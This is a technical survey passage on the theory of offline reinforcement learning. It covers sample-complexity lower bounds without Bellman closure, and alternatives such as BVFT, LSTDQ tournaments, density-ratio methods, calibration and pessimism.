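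With γ = 0.9, action 1 is worth about 3.04. Action 2 is worth about 2.03 in a low environment and 4.05 in a high one.

The rewards at Z make planted and unplanted states equally valuable, so the value function is the same whichever states are planted. Two functions therefore cover all the environments, f_low for the low ones and f_high for the high ones. But there are far more than two environments, since 1,000 intermediate states allow about 10^299 choices of which half is planted. The logarithm of the number of environments grows in proportion to |S|, which is how the construction avoids the obstacle that Chen and Jiang found for exponentially large families.

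One eighth of the data come from the start state, half from the intermediate states and three eighths from W, X and Y, with both actions equally common. The start state and W, X and Y each make up 1/16 of the data with a given action, so the ratio for them is at most 16. If there are N intermediate states, at least N/4 of them are planted, so a policy visits each planted state with probability at most 4/N. Each intermediate state with a given action makes up 1/(4N) of the data, so the ratio is at most 16 here too. Z does not appear in the data, but concentrability allows this because no policy reaches it.

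The observed rewards are the same in low and high environments, since only the reward at Z differs. The learner therefore has to work out from the transitions how often planted states lead to X. A few dozen transitions from planted states alone would be enough to tell a chance of 1/4 from a chance of 1/2. But the data mix planted and unplanted states in unknown proportions, and the last row of the table shows that the mixture looks identical in both families. If no intermediate state occurs twice in the dataset, the only relevant information the learner gets is that X, Y and Z appear in the proportions 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8.

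Foster and colleagues call this situation, in which the data include states that no policy can reach, over-coverage. They credit Xie and Jiang (2021) with first noticing that it can disrupt particular algorithms. The learner would do better if someone removed the unplanted states, even though this would halve the data. It cannot remove them itself because it cannot identify them.

With enough data, the learner can eventually work out the answer from repeated states. One sixteenth of the transitions record action 2 in the start state, and each of these identifies one planted state. If the data also contain a transition from that same state, the learner sees where a planted state leads. Among n transitions there are about n²/(32N) such coincidences. With a trillion intermediate states, 30 million transitions would yield about 30 of them, which is enough for a fairly reliable guess. So about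 √|S| samples suffice for this family, up to a constant, and |S|^(1/3) may not be the exact rate. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, because both numbers are astronomically large for the 84 by 84 greyscale images of the first section.

The proof bounds how well any test can distinguish a dataset generated by a randomly chosen low environment from one generated by a randomly chosen high environment. It compares both with a reference environment in which every intermediate state leads to X, Y and Z with the average probabilities. The difference between each family's data and the reference depends on how much two randomly chosen planted sets overlap. If a fraction θ of the states is planted, two such sets normally share about a fraction θ² of all the states, and an overlap of this size contributes nothing. Larger overlaps contribute, and each additional sample compounds their effect.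 For the effect of a typical excess ε over this size to stay small across n samples, ε must be of order 1/n. Overlaps with a larger excess have probability at most exp(−2ε²θN), but n samples can magnify their effect by a factor exponential in n, so ε²N must exceed a multiple of n. Together these conditions require N to be at least of order n³, so the lower bound on the number of samples grows as the cube root of N.

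Foster and colleagues show that, given a dataset of n ≤ (|S|−5)^(1/3)/20 transitions, any algorithm picks the wrong first action with probability at least ¼, averaged over the two families. With a trillion states, this result applies to datasets of up to about 500 transitions. At γ = 0.9, the wrong action lowers the value by about 1.01, so the expected loss is at least 0.25 in some environment.

The construction does not need a long horizon. Foster and colleagues note that it also works with three steps, whereas the bound of Wang and colleagues relies on errors growing over many steps. The construction also covers linear classes of dimension 2, with the two functions in F as features. An online learner could easily solve the problem by trying action 2 a few dozen times and counting how often it reaches X, however many states there are.

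### Closure and other ways out

The construction contains the double-sampling problem in an extreme form. When γ = 0.9, f_low gives every intermediate state the value 2.25. In a high environment, its Bellman backup is 4.5 at planted states and 1.5 at unplanted ones. One quarter of the states are planted, so the average backup is also 2.25. The Bellman errors therefore average to zero, and the mistake in f_low can be detected only from their squares. The naive squared loss does not detect it, because f_low has the same loss in low and high environments.

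The minimax algorithm could correct the loss with a helper class G that contains this backup. But the backup differs for each choice of planted states, so G would need a separate function for each choice. The log-size of G would be about 0.56·N, so the algorithm's bound would grow in proportion to the number of states. Closure fails here in the sense that no class of moderate size is closed for every environment in the family.

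This result does not imply that closure is necessary. Chen and Jiang had already said that proving their conjecture would not show this, since a different additional assumption might also rule out the hard environments. Several assumptions would do so in this construction. For example, a simulator could supply two independent next states from the same intermediate state. Both next states would be X with probability 1/32 in a low environment and 1/16 in a high one, and the learner could detect this difference without ever seeing a state twice. Deterministic transitions would also remove the difficulty.

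Another possibility is to assume pushforward concentrability, the stricter coverage condition mentioned earlier. It applies even to transitions from states that no policy reaches, so it fails in the construction, where unplanted states lead to Z and the data do not contain Z. If Z made up a fixed share of the data, a single observation of its reward would identify the family. Other methods use an additional class of functions to describe how often a policy visits each state compared with the data. Foster and colleagues point out that without prior knowledge such a class may also have to be prohibitively large, as in their construction, where the right function depends on which states are planted.

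### Data that policies could have collected

An obvious objection is that no log of past behaviour contains states that no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues answer it with a second theorem, in which the data come from a policy that chooses actions at random. F again contains two functions, including Q^π for every policy, and the concentrability coefficient is at most C, where C can be any number from 64 upwards. Some environment then causes at least a constant loss unless the number of samples is at least of order

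min{ |S|^(1/3)/(log|S|)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) }.

The learner therefore needs a number of samples that is polynomial in the number of states or exponential in either C or the effective horizon.

The first construction would fail if its unplanted states were reachable, because policies would then reach Z, the data would have to include it, and its reward would reveal the answer. The second construction therefore puts L layers of intermediate states between the start and Z. Action 2 can lead to any state in any layer, but each layer is half as likely as the one before. Planted states lead to X or Y as before. An unplanted state leads to Y or to a planted state in the next layer, and only the unplanted states of the last layer lead to Z.

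Z now makes up only about one part in 8·2^L of the data. With L = 20, that is about one transition in 8 million, so a smaller dataset will probably not include it. Without the reward at Z, the learner faces the same problem in the last layer as in the first construction, and cannot estimate that layer's value. Without that value, it cannot estimate the value of the layer before it, and the same is true of each earlier layer back to the start.

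Each term in the minimum limits the number of layers or the number of samples. The first term is the cube-root bound again, slightly weakened because the states are divided among the layers. The second appears because the concentrability coefficient can be as large as 32L, so a given C allows at most C/32 layers. The third appears because the difference in value between the two families shrinks roughly like γ^L/L and becomes too small to matter with more than about 1/(1−γ) layers.

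This makes the second theorem quantitatively weaker than the first. At C = 64, the smallest value allowed, 2^(C/32) is only 4. A bound of about one million requires C = 640 and γ of at least 0.95. The theorem still rules out any guarantee that is polynomial in all the usual quantities.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that these data are still unnatural. The policy runs for many steps, but the dataset contains only the first two steps of each run. In a discounted problem, these two steps are enough for a bounded concentrability coefficient because a single distribution μ is used for all steps. But the lower bound depends on omitting the later steps. Any intermediate state that a run reaches at the third step is planted, so a learner could see where planted states lead if the data included the third step and labelled it as such.

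### Merged states and whole trajectories

Jia and colleagues study finite-horizon policy evaluation, where the data must cover every step. They close this gap and also identify a quantity that determines how hard such problems can be. The quantity is based on the observation that a learner in a very large state space almost never sees the same state twice. If every function in F gives two states the same values, the learner cannot tell whether the states behave alike, and it can do little better than merge them.

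Merging produces a smaller model whose transitions are averages over the data. Suppose the policy to be evaluated always takes action a₁, and let x and x′ be groups of merged states at successive steps. The transition probability is

P̄(x′|x) = Σ_{s∈x} μ(s,a₁) · P(x′|s,a₁) / Σ_{s∈x} μ(s,a₁).

The aggregated concentrability coefficient compares how often the policy visits each group in this merged model with how often that group appears in the data, ignoring groups that together have a negligible probability. In Foster and colleagues' first construction, all the intermediate states form one group because both functions in F are constant on them. In the merged model, action 2 leads to Z with probability 3/8, although it never does in the real environment. The data do not contain Z, so the aggregated coefficient is infinite, while the ordinary one is at most 16.

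Jia and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on the worst-case number of samples in terms of this coefficient. Given any small model, a way of grouping its states and a data distribution, they construct large environments in which every algorithm needs about C̄/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors, where C̄ is the aggregated coefficient. The ordinary coefficient changes only by a constant factor, and F again has two members. For the upper bound, they show that an algorithm that merges states needs at most on the order of C̄·H⁶·log(|F|/δ)/ε⁴ samples with realizability alone. Here C̄ is the largest aggregated coefficient over the groupings that pairs of functions in F produce. The two bounds have different powers of ε, so the exact rate is still unknown.

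They then show that C̄ can be exponentially larger than C even when one policy generated all the data. Their example has three positions at each step. "Advance" moves from position 1 to position 2, and from 2 to 3. "Wait" keeps the current position with probability ½ and otherwise moves to position 3. No action leaves position 3. An episode starts in position 3 half the time and otherwise almost always in position 1. The policy to be evaluated always advances, so it is in position 3 from the third step onwards. The policy that collected the data advances only once in H² steps. F does not distinguish positions 1 and 2.

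The ordinary coefficient is of order H³, because the policy being evaluated leaves positions 1 and 2 so quickly that the data need to cover them well only at the first two steps. In the merged model, the policy seems to stay there much longer. Most of the data for the merged group come from position 1, and advancing from there leads to position 2, which is in the same group. The merged model therefore predicts that the policy stays in the group with probability at least (H−1)/(H+2) at each step. With H = 30, the predicted chance that the policy is still in the group at the last step is at least 2.6 percent, whereas the data include the group at that step less than once in a billion episodes.

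Together with the general lower bound, this example proves that policy evaluation can require a number of samples exponential in H, even when C is of order H³, F has two members and the data come from all steps of a single policy. In the large version of the example, each position produces so many different observations that the learner cannot recognize the position.

Foster and colleagues had asked whether whole trajectories, instead of separate transitions, would get around their lower bounds. In this environment they would help, because a learner could look at the state two steps later, given the two actions taken in between, and work out the policy's value. Jia and colleagues block this by replacing each step with K copies of it. At every copy except the last, the data-collecting policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One keeps the current state, and the other replaces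 it with a fresh draw from the data distribution for that step. After K−1 of these choices, the state is almost certainly independent of everything that came before, so a trajectory contains little more information than a set of separate transitions. The policy being evaluated always keeps its state, so its value does not change, and the concentrability coefficient at most doubles. In the worst case, policy evaluation from whole trajectories therefore also takes exponentially many samples.

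The proof relies on an action that erases the past, which few real systems have, and Jia and colleagues suggest looking for assumptions under which trajectories do help. Tkachuk and colleagues have shown that linear all-policy realizability is one such assumption. Jia and colleagues' lower bounds also apply only to evaluating a given policy, and their paper leaves open whether finding a good policy from such data is equally hard.

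## Batch learning without closure: the conditions that can replace it

The lower bounds rule out any batch method that relies on realizability and concentrability alone. A method can add closure, or it can instead require stricter coverage, a well-conditioned linear system, a second function class or complete trajectories. Each alternative changes what the learner must know about the environment or the data, and some also weaken the guarantee.

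### Comparing candidates two at a time

Piecewise-constant classes don't need closure. As in the earlier clock example, fitted Q-iteration on such a class converges to Q* if the class contains Q* and every group has enough data. Few useful classes are piecewise constant, but *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) exploits this property for any finite class. Its algorithm, Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), builds a separate grouping for every pair of candidate functions.

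Take two functions f and f′ with values between 0 and V_max, and round both to a grid of width ε. Two state-action pairs belong to the same group if they agree on the rounded values of both f and f′. Each function has about V_max/ε rounded values, so there are about (V_max/ε)² groups, however many states the environment has. For example, V_max = 10 and ε = 0.5 give 20 · 20 = 400 groups. The functions that are constant on each group include f and f′ up to rounding, so this small class is realizable, up to the same rounding, if either f or f′ is Q*.

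The grouping also avoids the double-sampling problem. A learner in a large state space may never see the same state-action pair twice, but it sees the same group many times. It can therefore average the labels r + γ · max over a′ of f(s′,a′) within each group before comparing them with f, which reduces the noise that would otherwise inflate the squared error. Let T_φ f denote the function that assigns each pair its group's average label. The score of f against f′ is the root-mean-square difference between f and T_φ f over the data.

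In the three-state example of double sampling, the naive loss was lower for the wrong values (0.5, 0.75, 0.25) than for the true values (0.5, 1, 0). With fine rounding, the three states fall into separate groups, and the average labels are (0.5, 1, 0) for both candidates. The true values therefore score 0, and the wrong ones score about 0.18.

Grouping by all the candidates at once would create far too many groups. Ten functions with 20 rounded values each could produce 10 trillion. BVFT instead scores each function against every other, one pair at a time, and picks the function whose worst score is smallest. Q* scores close to zero in all its comparisons because the grouping for any pair that includes Q* can represent it. Every other function is also compared with Q*, and that comparison reveals its error. Comparisons between two wrong functions may be meaningless, but they can only raise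 a wrong function's worst score.

To lose at most ε·V_max, BVFT needs a number of transitions of order

C² · ln(|F|/δ) / ( ε⁴ · (1−γ)⁸ ),

up to further logarithms. Apart from the logarithm, this is the square of the bound for fitted Q-iteration under closure. The extra cost comes from the number of groups, because an accurate policy requires much finer rounding than 0.5. With V_max = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and C = 4, the proof uses a grid width of about 0.0003, which allows a billion groups.

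Comparing all pairs in a large class would also take too long. The method is practical for model selection, where the candidates are a few dozen functions that other algorithms have produced. For m candidates and n transitions, the running time is of order m²n, according to *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

The C in this bound is larger than the usual concentrability coefficient. Xie and Jiang require pushforward concentrability, P(s′|s,a)/μ(s′) ≤ C_S for every transition, and they require every action to have probability at least 1/C_A in each state of the data, so C is the product C_S·C_A. They need the stricter condition because errors spread along the merged model's transitions, which can lead to states that no real policy would reach. Merging preserves pushforward concentrability because each merged transition probability is an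 average of real ones, which are all at most C_S·μ(s′).

Ordinary concentrability has no such property, as one of their examples shows. With γ = 0.9, the learner chooses at the start between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1.9. An unreachable state s₃ gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₄, which is worth 0 but is missing from the data. Since s₃ also has value 1, it shares a group with the worse action. If a candidate gives s₄ the value 10, the label at s₃ becomes 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10, while the label for the worse action is still 1. Two thirds of the group's data come from s₃, so the average label is 7. If the candidate also assigns 7 to the group, it gets a perfect score of zero, but its greedy policy picks the worse action.

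The tournament also narrowed the search for a lower bound. Xie and Jiang pointed out that, because the tournament reduces any class to pairs, a proof of Chen and Jiang's conjecture would have to work even for a class of two functions or a piecewise-constant class. The construction by Foster and colleagues uses a class of two functions.

The stricter coverage is achievable in some large environments. Suppose every action mixes d fixed lotteries over next states, as in the special case of linear MDPs described earlier, and the start distribution is also such a mixture. If the states in the data follow the average of the d lotteries and the actions are uniformly random, then C is at most d·|A|. Closure of the linear class would require the learner to know the mixing proportions for every state and action. BVFT works without them but requires data that cover all the lotteries.

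### Solving a linear system

For linear classes, least-squares temporal difference learning for Q-functions (LSTDQ) replaces the sequence of regressions with one system of equations. Suppose the task is to evaluate a policy π, and Q^π(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ*⟩ for known features φ. Write φ′ for the features of the next state and the action π takes there. The Bellman equation says that

⟨φ(s,a), θ*⟩ = R(s,a) + γ · E[ ⟨φ′, θ*⟩ | s,a ].

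Multiplying both sides by φ(s,a) and averaging over the data gives Aθ* = b, where

A = E_μ[ φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ ] and b = E_μ[ φ·r ].

Both averages are linear in the next state's features, so one observed next state per pair is enough to estimate them without bias. If A is invertible, θ* is the only solution.

With finite data, the learner has estimates Â and b̂ and solves Âθ̂ = b̂. Then

A(θ* − θ̂) = b − Aθ̂ = (b − b̂) + (Â − A)θ̂,

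and dividing by the smallest singular value of A, written σ_min(A), gives

‖θ* − θ̂‖ ≤ ( ‖b − b̂‖ + ‖Â − A‖·‖θ̂‖ ) / σ_min(A).

The estimation errors in the numerator shrink like 1/√n, so the number of transitions needed grows like 1/(σ_min(A)²·ε²). This argument does not use closure. Because the bound is on the error in the weights, it also limits the error at every state and action with bounded features, including those missing from the data.

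LSTDQ's success now depends on σ_min(A), which is hard to interpret. In the two-state environment with the single feature (1, 2), let p be the fraction of the data from state 1. Then A = 4 − 3p − γ(4 − 2p), which is 0.4 − 1.2p for γ = 0.9. With equal data from both states, A is −0.2, and LSTDQ finds the correct weight although fitted Q-iteration diverges. With p = 0.1, A is 0.28. At p = ⅓, A is zero and LSTDQ fails, even though the data cover both states well. σ_min(A) therefore behaves unlike any ordinary notion of coverage, because as p rises from 0.1, the problem gets harder, becomes unsolvable at p = ⅓, and then gets easier again.

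Jiang and Xie list further problems. A redundant feature makes σ_min(A) zero although it does no harm to the class, and multiplying all features by a constant changes σ_min(A) without changing the problem. The condition has a clear meaning only when the data distribution is invariant under π, so that φ and φ′ have the same distribution. For any vector u, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

uᵀAu = E[⟨φ,u⟩²] − γ·E[⟨φ,u⟩⟨φ′,u⟩] ≥ (1−γ) · E[⟨φ,u⟩²],

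so A is invertible whenever the data vary in every feature direction. But data with this property already come from the policy that the learner wants to evaluate, and off-policy evaluation exists for cases where such data are unavailable.

### From linear features to arbitrary candidates

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, combined LSTDQ with the tournament idea. Given two candidates Q_i and Q_j, one of which is Q^π, they use the candidates themselves as two features. Q^π is then linear in the features, with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1), whatever form the functions have. Checking how badly each weight vector violates Aθ = b, and extending the comparison to m candidates, gives the loss

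max over k of | E_μ[ Q_k(s,a) · ( Q_i(s,a) − r − γQ_i(s′,π(s′)) ) ] |.

Their method, LSTD-Tournament, picks the candidate with the smallest loss on held-out data. In the three-state example, the true values have loss 0 and the wrong values have loss 0.0625.

LSTD-Tournament needs a number of transitions that grows like log(m)/ε², instead of BVFT's 1/ε⁴, and has no rounding width to choose. It also outperformed BVFT and the other baselines in experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. However, its guarantee requires the matrix A for Q^π and each other candidate to be well conditioned. This is a problem in model selection, because two networks trained with slightly different settings may compute almost the same function. Their matrix is then nearly singular and the bound becomes very weak, although it hardly matters which of the two the learner picks.

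van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, removed this sensitivity by multiplying the residual by the difference Q_i − Q_j instead of by Q_k. The reason for this choice is clearest when Q_j is Q^π. Let e = Q_i − Q^π, and write P_π e for the average of e at the next state under π. The Bellman error of Q_i is e − γP_π e, so multiplying by e and averaging gives

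E_μ[e²] − γ · E_μ[ e · P_π e ].

If this is at least a fixed fraction of E_μ[e²], a condition called coercivity, a small score implies a small error. Both quantities shrink together as Q_i approaches Q^π, so near-duplicates cause no problem. The method also subtracts a penalty from each score, so the guarantee can hold even when no candidate is exactly right. On Hopper, the method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament, and on the DeepOPE benchmark the two were about equal. Coercivity still depends on how the data distribution relates to π, so it is hard to verify off-policy.

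### Measuring misalignment instead of assuming it away

The minimax algorithm of Antos and colleagues fails without closure because its correction for label noise subtracts too much. With G = F, the expected loss of f is

‖f − T^π f‖²_μ − min over g ∈ F of ‖g − T^π f‖²_μ.

The standard analysis treats the second term as an approximation error and bounds it by its largest value over the whole class, the inherent Bellman error. Zanette, in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, observed that this is too pessimistic if F contains Q^π. An algorithm that is doing well only considers functions with small Bellman errors, so the relevant quantity is

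I(r) = the inherent Bellman error over those f ∈ F with ‖f − T^π f‖_μ ≤ r.

I(r) equals the ordinary inherent Bellman error when r is infinite. Under realizability, I(0) is zero, because a function with no Bellman error on the data exactly fits its own backup there. How fast I(r) falls as r shrinks determines how hard the problem is.

The coefficient β, defined earlier, is the largest fraction of the Bellman error that the class cannot capture, so the second term of the loss is at most β²·‖f − T^π f‖²_μ. The loss is therefore at least (1−β²)·‖f − T^π f‖²_μ. If β < 1, the Bellman error goes to zero as the loss does. Violating closure then multiplies the amount of data needed instead of adding a permanent error.

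In the two-state environment with equal data and γ = 0.5, β² is 0.2, so the loss retains 80 percent of the squared Bellman error. With γ = 0.9 the loss retains less than 5 percent, and by this calculation the learner needs about 21 times as many transitions as under closure. With γ = 5/6 it retains nothing. If the weights are unbounded, the ordinary inherent Bellman error is infinite in all three cases, so it is the same at γ = 0.5, where learning is easy, as at γ = 5/6, where it is impossible.

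At γ = 5/6 the LSTDQ matrix A is also zero, which is expected because β is always below 1 for a linear class when A is invertible. But β is a cleaner measure than σ_min(A) because rescaling the features or adding a redundant one doesn't change it, and its definition also applies to nonlinear classes. The guarantee assumes ordinary concentrability, and it covers fitted Q-evaluation whenever that algorithm converges. β is still hard to find in practice because it depends on backups that the learner cannot compute.

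### A second class for density ratios

A different approach avoids squaring the Bellman error. By the identity used earlier for the minimax algorithm, the error in the value that f predicts for π is E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ] / (1−γ), an average with no square in it. The average is over the policy's own visits d^π, but the data follow μ. Let w^π(s,a) = d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a) be the density ratio between them. Reweighting the data by w^π turns the average over d^π into an average over μ. The learner doesn't know w^π, but suppose it has a class W that contains it. Then the absolute error of f is at most

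max over w ∈ W of | E_μ[ w(s,a) · ( f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π(s′)) ) ] | / (1−γ).

The learner can estimate this loss from single transitions, because the observed next state enters linearly, and then minimize it over f ∈ F. Extra functions in W don't cause bias, since Q^π has zero Bellman error everywhere and so zero loss for every w. Jiang and Xie credit the method to Uehara and colleagues (2020).

If F contains Q^π, W contains w^π and no function in W exceeds B, the number of transitions needed for an error of ε·V_max is of order

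B² · log(|F||W|/δ) / ( ε² · (1−γ)² ).

B must be at least the concentrability coefficient C of the target policy, and the dependence on B² improves to B if every w averages 1 over the data, as a true density ratio does. The rate then matches that of the minimax algorithm under closure. The class G, which must contain the backup of every function in F, is replaced by a class W that must contain one particular function.

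The guarantee is also narrower, because it covers the policy's value but not the value of every state. In the three-state example, suppose every episode starts in s and the data contain the states in the same proportions as the policy visits them, so that w^π = 1. The wrong values (0.5, 0.75, 0.25) have Bellman errors of 0, −0.25 and 0.25, which average to zero, so with W = {w^π} the method may return them. It still predicts the policy's value correctly, since 0.5 is right for the start state. But a learner that used these values to choose between going to s₁ and a guaranteed reward of 0.8 would wrongly take the reward.

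Finding a suitable W is hard in general, as in Foster and colleagues' construction, but W can be simpler if the Bellman errors of F are linear in some features φ. Jiang and Xie show that W then only needs to contain a function that reproduces the average features under d^π. One such function is itself linear in φ, so in a linear MDP with known features, the learner can build W without knowing the true density ratio. Density ratios can also help when the data cover only some policies, including the comparison policy.

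### Reweighted regressions and calibration

A learner that knows the density ratio can also use it to repair fitted Q-evaluation. T^π shrinks the largest difference between two functions, whereas least squares on a linear class never increases their average squared difference over the data. The algorithm can diverge because these are different norms. They become compatible under a distribution ν that is invariant under π. Averaging over next states cannot increase the mean square, and the next state-action pair again follows ν, so

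‖T^π f − T^π f′‖_ν ≤ γ · ‖f − f′‖_ν.

If the regression weights its errors by ν/μ, each round multiplies the estimate's distance from Q^π by at most γ, and realizability alone is enough for convergence. In the two-state environment, the invariant distribution ν puts all its weight on state 2, so the weighted regression ignores the data from state 1. This reduces the growth factor per round from 1.08 to 0.9.

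Reweighting the data to the policy's own visits d^π guarantees coercivity, because at most a fraction √γ of E[e²] can cancel. At γ = 0.9, at least 5 percent remains. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) describes a 2025 method by van der Laan and Kallus that reweights fitted Q-evaluation in this way, using a stationary density ratio. Van der Laan and colleagues use weights for a similar purpose in model selection. Both methods require estimating a density ratio, and errors in that estimate affect the result.

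Calibration starts from a finished value predictor and requires neither closure nor realizability. In another 2025 paper, van der Laan and Kallus group states by their predicted value and replace the prediction in each group with the group's average Bellman target. They then recompute the targets and repeat. As in BVFT, averaging within groups reduces noise, but here a single function defines the groups, and they might not be able to represent the true values.

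This limits what calibration can correct. If two equally common states both have a predicted value of 5 but are really worth 4 and 6, the average is already right and both predictions stay at 5. Morimura instead trains a model of the prediction error on a small sample collected with the target policy, groups states by their predicted error, and adds a correction to each group. In the example, a good error model would put the two states in different groups. The bound on the final error has one term for imperfect calibration and another proportional to

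(1/(1−γ)) · (root-mean-square variation of the true prediction error within groups).

The second term also contains a coverage factor, which compares the data with the long-run behaviour of the merged model rather than with that of the real environment, much as in BVFT. In tests on a synthetic environment, a customer-relations simulator and three robot-control tasks, the method always improved on the original predictor, even in cases where calibrating by predicted value made the predictor worse.

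The closure assumption is needed again if the error model learns from single transitions. Such a model estimates the predictor's Bellman error, but the value error at a state also depends on the Bellman errors at later states. Morimura's bound for this case includes the inherent Bellman error of the class of functions of the predicted error, multiplied by a factor of order 1/(1−γ)². Training on the total rewards of complete episodes avoids this term.

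### Complete trajectories and low-stakes states

Trajectory data can also replace closure when every policy has a linear value function. Tkachuk and colleagues proved in 2024 that linear all-policy realizability and concentrability are enough to find a nearly optimal policy if the data are complete trajectories from a single behaviour policy. A shortened version of the environment satisfies linear completeness even if the original does not.

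A state is low-stakes if all its actions have nearly the same value, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. The agent loses little by following the behaviour policy in such states. Skipping them gives an environment in which each action leads directly to the next high-stakes state and earns the sum of the rewards along the way.

To see why this shortened environment is a linear MDP, take a high-stakes state z. Some policy π gives two actions b and b′ different values there. Let π choose b at z, and let π′ be the same policy except that it chooses b′ at z. With a finite horizon, an episode visits z at most once, so for any earlier pair (s,a),

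Q^π(s,a) − Q^π′(s,a) = Pr(π reaches z from (s,a)) · ( Q^π(z,b) − Q^π(z,b′) ).

The left side is linear in φ(s,a) by assumption, and the last factor is a nonzero constant, so the probability of reaching z is linear in φ(s,a). Some routes to z may pass through other high-stakes states. Each of these routes contributes a linear probability times a constant, so subtracting them, working forward one step at a time, leaves a linear expression for the probability that z is the first high-stakes state after (s,a). The expected reward before the first high-stakes state is also linear, since it equals Q^π(s,a) minus the expected value at that state. Low-stakes states must be removed because the last factor is close to zero there, and dividing by it would produce very large weights.

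Ke and colleagues' example of all-policy realizability without closure becomes trivial under this construction. Closure failed there because the features allowed a function that gave s₂ the value 1 and s₃ the value 0. Each of these states has only one action, so both are low-stakes. Once the learner skips them, both actions in s₁ earn 2 and end the episode, and the function that broke closure never arises.

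The construction also explains why the learner needs trajectories. The regression label for (s,a) is now the reward collected up to the next high-stakes state plus the value of that state. A trajectory contains such a label because the behaviour policy chose all the skipped actions. A single transition into a low-stakes state ends before the next high-stakes state, so it doesn't contain the full label. The learner must also infer which states are low-stakes, but it only needs to see the features, not the states themselves.

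In a later paper, Tkachuk and colleagues reduced the bound on the number of trajectories needed to find a policy within ε of optimal to order C³H⁷d³/ε², an improvement by a factor of C·d. Even with C = 4, H = 10, d = 10 and ε = 1, the bound is about 640 billion before constants and logarithms. They also proved the first polynomial bound for evaluating a given policy in this setting, of order C⁵H⁷d³/ε². The 2024 result did not cover evaluation because its algorithm works like value iteration and never evaluates intermediate policies. The new algorithm must be given the behaviour policy.

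These results depend on realizability for every policy. Jia and colleagues' lower bound for evaluation from trajectories applies when the class is only guaranteed to contain the value function of the policy being evaluated. Tkachuk and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Liu and co-authors that finding a good policy is also intractable when the class is only guaranteed to contain Q*.

The sample sizes below omit constants, logarithms other than those of class sizes, and the scale of the rewards.

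| Method | Function class | Added condition | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted Q-iteration, for comparison | F closed under T | concentrability | good policy from C·log\|F\|/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) transitions |
| BVFT | F contains Q* | pushforward concentrability, all actions in the data | good policy from C²·log\|F\|/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) transitions |
| LSTDQ | Q^π linear in known features | A invertible | accurate Q^π; data grow like 1/(σ_min(A)²ε²) |
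| LSTD-Tournament | Q^π among m candidates | A invertible for Q^π paired with each other candidate | value of π; data grow like log(m)/(σ_min(A)²ε²) |
| Minimax with misalignment β | F contains Q^π | β < 1, concentrability | value of π; more data needed as β approaches 1 |
| Density ratios | F contains Q^π | W contains w^π and has bound B | value of π from B²·log(\|F\|\|W\|)/(ε²(1−γ)²) transitions |
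| Reweighted fitted Q-evaluation | Q^π linear in known features | density ratio for an invariant distribution | convergence to Q^π |
| Error-guided calibration | any value predictor | coverage in the merged model | removes only errors that the groups can distinguish |
| Skipping low-stakes states, finding a policy | Q^π linear for every π | trajectories, concentrability | good policy from C³H⁷d³/ε² trajectories |
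| Skipping low-stakes states, evaluating a policy | Q^π linear for every π | trajectories, concentrability, known behaviour policy | value of π from C⁵H⁷d³/ε² trajectories |

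## Batch learning when the data cover only some policies

Most of the guarantees so far for finding a good policy need data that cover every policy the learner might choose. The logbook of the operator who always services the machine covers only one policy. The function that assigns 8 to running and 0.5 + 0.9 · 8 = 7.7 to servicing satisfies f = T f on every recorded transition, so no amount of such data can rule it out. Its greedy policy wrongly runs the machine. Closure does not prevent this error, because the class of all value tables is closed and contains this function.

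### Pessimism

The usual remedy is pessimism. For each policy, the learner finds the lowest value consistent with the data, then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. In the logbook example, the data determine that always servicing has a value of 5, but the value of running could be as low as 0, so a pessimistic learner services the machine.

Jiang and Xie explain the principle in a setting with no transitions, where the learner only has to pick a slot machine. Suppose one machine pays 1 with probability 0.8 and appears in the data 10,000 times, while 100 others pay 1 with probability 0.5 and appear three times each. At least one of the others has almost certainly paid out all three times, so a learner that picks the machine with the highest average will pick a bad one. Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of error that hold for all 101 machines at once with probability 0.95.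 The margin is 0.02 for the first machine and more than 1 for each of the others. A learner that subtracts the margin from each average and picks the machine with the highest result will pick the first.

The general argument takes one line. Let R(a) be the true value of option a, let L(a) be a valid lower bound on it, and let â be the option with the highest lower bound. For any other option a*,

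R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*).

The loss is at most the amount by which the learner underestimates a*, however uncertain it is about the other options. The option a* doesn't have to be the best one, so even if the data contain little information about the best option, the learner can still match the best of those the data cover well.

### Closure for the comparison policy

With many states, it is harder to find a valid lower bound. One could estimate each policy's value and subtract a margin of error, but the margin depends on the policy's concentrability coefficient, which the learner can't compute without knowing the transitions. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by keeping a set of functions for each policy π in a class Π:

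F_π = { f ∈ F : L_D(f; f) − min over g ∈ F of L_D(g; f) ≤ ε₀ }.

The left side of the inequality is the minimax algorithm's corrected loss, with labels r + γf(s′,π(s′)). The threshold ε₀ is of order V_max² · log(|F||Π|/δ)/n. The lower bound for π is the smallest value that any function in F_π assigns to π in the start state, and the algorithm outputs the policy with the highest lower bound.

Let J(π) be the true value of π from the start state, and let π_c be the comparison policy, which may be any policy in Π. With high probability, the output π̂ satisfies

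J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · V_max/(1−γ) · √( C_πc · log(|F||Π|/δ)/n ),

where C_πc is the concentrability coefficient of π_c alone. To lose at most ε·V_max, the algorithm needs of order C_πc · log(|F||Π|/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)²) transitions. This is the rate of the minimax algorithm under full coverage, except for the extra term log|Π|.

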